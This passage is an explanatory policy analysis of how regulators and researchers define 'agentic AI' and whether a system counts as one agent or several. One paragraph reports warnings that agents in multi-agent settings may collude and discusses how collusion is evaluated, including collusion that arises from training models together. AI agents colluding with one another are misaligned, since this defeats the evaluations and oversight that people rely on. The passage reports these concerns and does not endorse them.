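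Other definitions allow for several agents in one system. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a system that acts with some autonomy towards a goal, and "agentic AI" generally for several such agents that coordinate their work. Reid and colleagues require each agent to have a loop in which it plans, acts and observes the result. If one copy of a model in a coding program delegates to three others, and each has its own loop, each would meet this requirement.

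| Source | What it counts | The coding program |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Running copies with their own loops | Four agents |
| OECD | Agents, and systems of coordinated agents | Four agents in one agentic AI system |
| Nannini and colleagues, on the AI Act | Systems and general-purpose models | Probably one system, built on one model |

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise two European bodies for defining agentic AI by the number of communicating models. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, reserves the term for an orchestrator that coordinates several agents. A European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system". Osmond and Jego argue that this is the wrong criterion, because a single model that works in a loop and can change a live database may do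 serious harm, while several models that only exchange messages may be able to do very little.

They are right about the source of the harm, but these definitions have done limited practical damage so far. Neither is law, and the EDPS does have a term for the single autonomous system, "AI agent". Usage also varies more than the criticism implies. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority's research lab, finds that institutions broadly treat agentic AI as a multi-agent system. But it also quotes Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, as saying that such a system has "one or more agents". The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, so one agent may contain several models.

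The number of agents matters for regulation because some failures arise only when agents interact. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns that agents in multi-agent settings may collude. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion among the propensities of a model that need evaluation, according to a policy brief by Nugteren for the Canadian research institute Mila. Evaluating a model for collusion makes sense when the agents are copies of it, since they have the same tendencies in every role. This approach fits less well when the collusion comes from training two different models together, because evaluating either one alone could miss it.

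None of these definitions depends on whether the modules were trained together. If a future law attached duties to "agentic AI" as the EDPS and the landscape report define it, a developer might avoid those duties by merging two models into one, or become subject to them by splitting one model's work between two prompts, possibly without changing what the system can do.
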